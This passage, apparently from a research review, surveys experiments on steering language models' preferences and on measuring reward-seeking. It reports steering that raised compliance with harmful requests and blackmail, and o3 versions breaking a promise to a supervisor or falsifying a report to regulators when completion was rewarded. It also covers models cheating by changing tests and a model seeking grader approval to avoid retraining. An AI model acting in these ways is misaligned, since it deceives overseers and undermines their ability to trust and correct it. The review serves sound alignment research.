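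Unlike a signal for "do this next," the preference vector gives graded scores to tasks that appear alone in a prompt. It also acts before the choice reaches the end of the message, so it is unlikely to be a record of a choice already made. And it can make a passage look unethical when there is no task to pick, which a signal for "do this next" should not do. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business documents, some containing a hidden ethical problem, such as a tip about a secret company takeover. When they subtracted the vector at the corresponding passage in harmless versions of the documents, Gemma reported a nonexistent problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they subtracted it at a neutral passage of similar length.

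But these arguments don't fully show that a probe's predictions and the effects of steering depend on the same component. A probe's direction may mix several components, including one that tracks how much the model likes a task and another that causes later layers to use that information. The first could account for the probe's predictions, and the second for the changes in the model's choices under steering.

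The interpretation that the vector increases obedience to the character has more support than Gilg and colleagues' summary suggests. On open-ended questions, adding the vector raised the evil character's average evilness rating from 3.1 to 4.9, while the ordinary assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 95% under the evil character, compared with 45% for the assistant.

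Several results count against this reading. Steering could make the evil character choose harmless tasks, and it still controlled the choice when the researchers moved the character's description to an earlier message. They also tested prompts that gave the model conflicting tastes, such as loving math but finding cheese tedious, with a math problem about cheese as the task. The prompt doesn't determine how to weigh these tastes, yet changes in the probe's reading correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. Strong steering in the positive direction also made the assistant, which has no character prompt to obey, turn down work as beneath it.

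The evidence against salience as an explanation is weaker. The biography test shows that the probe distinguishes loving a topic from hating it, but not that the added vector does. The vector could make a task more attractive simply by making it stand out from the other. Gemma also had only one choice to make, so it never had to continue a steered task after a setback.

### Attaching good and bad feelings to an option

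Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic also changed a model's preferences by steering it along directions for emotions. They identified 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering along these directions also increased misbehavior such as blackmail. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work and reports that emotion directions in two small open models also line up along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, but it does not repeat the steering. An added emotion could change a preference by making an activity seem better, or by putting the model in a mood that affects all its answers.

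Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated these possibilities by steering the model at one time and asking it to choose at another. Their steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and on passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. The model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, say K7 and M2, six times each and writes a few sentences about each visit. It then chooses which zone to continue in.

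In the main version, the model writes all the descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then run the same text through the model again, adding the vector only at the words about one zone. They switch the steering off before asking for a choice. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier words and uses them when processing later words, so the steering can affect the choice only through these stored results. More positive steering made the model favor the steered zone, and more negative steering made it favor the other. The effect was robust in five of seven open models. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects.

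The vector can't have marked an option as the answer to the question, because the steering took place before the model read the question. A lingering mood doesn't explain the result either, since it should affect both zones. To test whether the steered zone merely stood out, Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question, which would not have happened if salience were the cause.

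Gemma-3-27B, the only model in which Gilg and colleagues' vector steers choices, was one of the two models without a robust effect. Nobody has yet run the "avoid" test with that vector. The results in the other models make a mere salience effect less likely for directions of this kind, but they don't rule it out for the Gemma vector.

In a further experiment, some versions of the text described visits by someone called Maya instead of the model. Steering the words about Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering the words about its own visits did. It also changed the model's prediction of which zone a third person, Sam, would choose, although Sam had never been to either. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mainly stores the effect of steering as a value of the zone, which applies to whoever is choosing.

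The intervention might equally have given the model a belief that the zone is pleasant, like the gridworld agent's belief about where the apple is. A model that has always preferred pleasant places would change its choice if it acquired a false belief about which place is pleasant. The predictions about Sam fit this explanation better, because a new taste of the model's own would give no reason to expect Sam to share it.

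Training on preferences seems to create the link between the stored signal and the choice. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages of OLMo-2-32B's training and found that the effect was very small in the base model and arose mainly during direct preference optimization. The direction from unpleasant to pleasant was present from the start and barely changed, so training apparently taught the model to act on it. Han and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their emoji mazes.

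OLMo could also act to change its own state. Berg and Kaiser gave it a tool that switched off an unexplained "adjustment" to its next response. It used the tool in about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random steering. It did not switch positive steering on significantly more often than it did after no steering. This behavior continued over several turns, unlike a single choice between labels. But the model could read its own gloomy text, so it may have been fixing that text rather than escaping a state.

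### What a general direction can't reveal

Even if attaching a vector to an option makes a language model prefer that option, we still don't know why the model normally prefers one option to another. A model trained with rewards for working code might value the code itself, the user's satisfaction, or a high score from the automated grader that assigns the reward. Attaching a general preference signal to an option would make a model with any of these values choose it, because the signal takes effect after the model has judged the option by its own standard.

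The signal may be more general than preference. Gilg and colleagues' probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, and this distinction also reversed when Gemma was prompted to lie compulsively. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an axis that encodes both how good something is and whether the model accepts a claim as true. Steering along this axis makes models construct a rationale for the resulting judgment, even if doing so makes them less factually accurate.

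An experimenter can test what a model values by changing its beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. If a mouse runs to the corner of a maze where the cheese is, moving the cheese shows whether the mouse wants the cheese or the corner. Changing where the mouse believes the cheese is should show the same thing, because only a mouse that wants cheese will go to the new location. Editing a belief can therefore reveal an agent's existing goal, though it is a poor way to give the agent a new one.

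### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to OpenAI's o3 and other language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change this belief, they trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides that describe the grader's preferences. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so the trained model can't imitate such behavior from them.

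The researchers used trivial choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a comprehension, which does the same in one line. Changing only the model's belief about the grader did not work, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and switched to comprehensions.

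Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model that the grader and users have opposing preferences. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another learned the reverse. The table shows how different models should behave, and what steering a general preference direction toward comprehensions would do in each case.

| What the model values | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Steering toward comprehensions |
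|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Comprehensions | Loops | More comprehensions |
| The users' wishes | Loops | Comprehensions | More comprehensions |
| Comprehensions themselves, because past training rewarded them | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | More comprehensions |

The middle two columns separate valuing reward from valuing what was rewarded. The last column is the same for all three models. The measure is the difference in log odds between the two copies:

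gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

R is how often the model shows the feature f, and logit R is its log odds. A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader, and a negative gap means it favors the other party. A gap of zero means both beliefs have equal influence.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already favored the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome that.

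They then tested four versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later versions had merely learned the documents better, those other gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others.

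A more serious choice was between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise when the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
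| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In log odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion. It apparently behaved from the start as if completion were rewarded, and became honest mainly after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

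Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a setting where they learned to cheat by changing the tests for their code. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The documents don't mention changing tests, so a habit limited to changing tests should not have produced these increases.

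A model that keeps its old coding style may not care what the grader wants, or it may not recall the documents during the task. Some models answered direct questions about the implanted facts correctly but then failed to use them. Further training can also change a model in unintended ways. The documents about one party may be more persuasive than those about another, which could distort a comparison between the grader and users. This is less of a problem when comparing early and late versions trained on the same documents. The trend also comes from a single training run.

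The method works on beliefs, so it doesn't locate a value signal inside the network. Steering could help if it targeted the model's representation of the grader instead of a general preference. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that steering against such a representation in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training. This result links an internal signal to reward-seeking more closely than a direction for liking tasks can. However, a model may also need to represent the grader just to work out what the task requires.

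The method also doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake. A model might seek approval only to keep its developers from retraining it, just as the gridworld agent may look for a key only to reach the apple. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking. An experimenter could tell them apart by teaching the model that the grader's scores no longer affect its training. A model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining should then stop siding with the grader.
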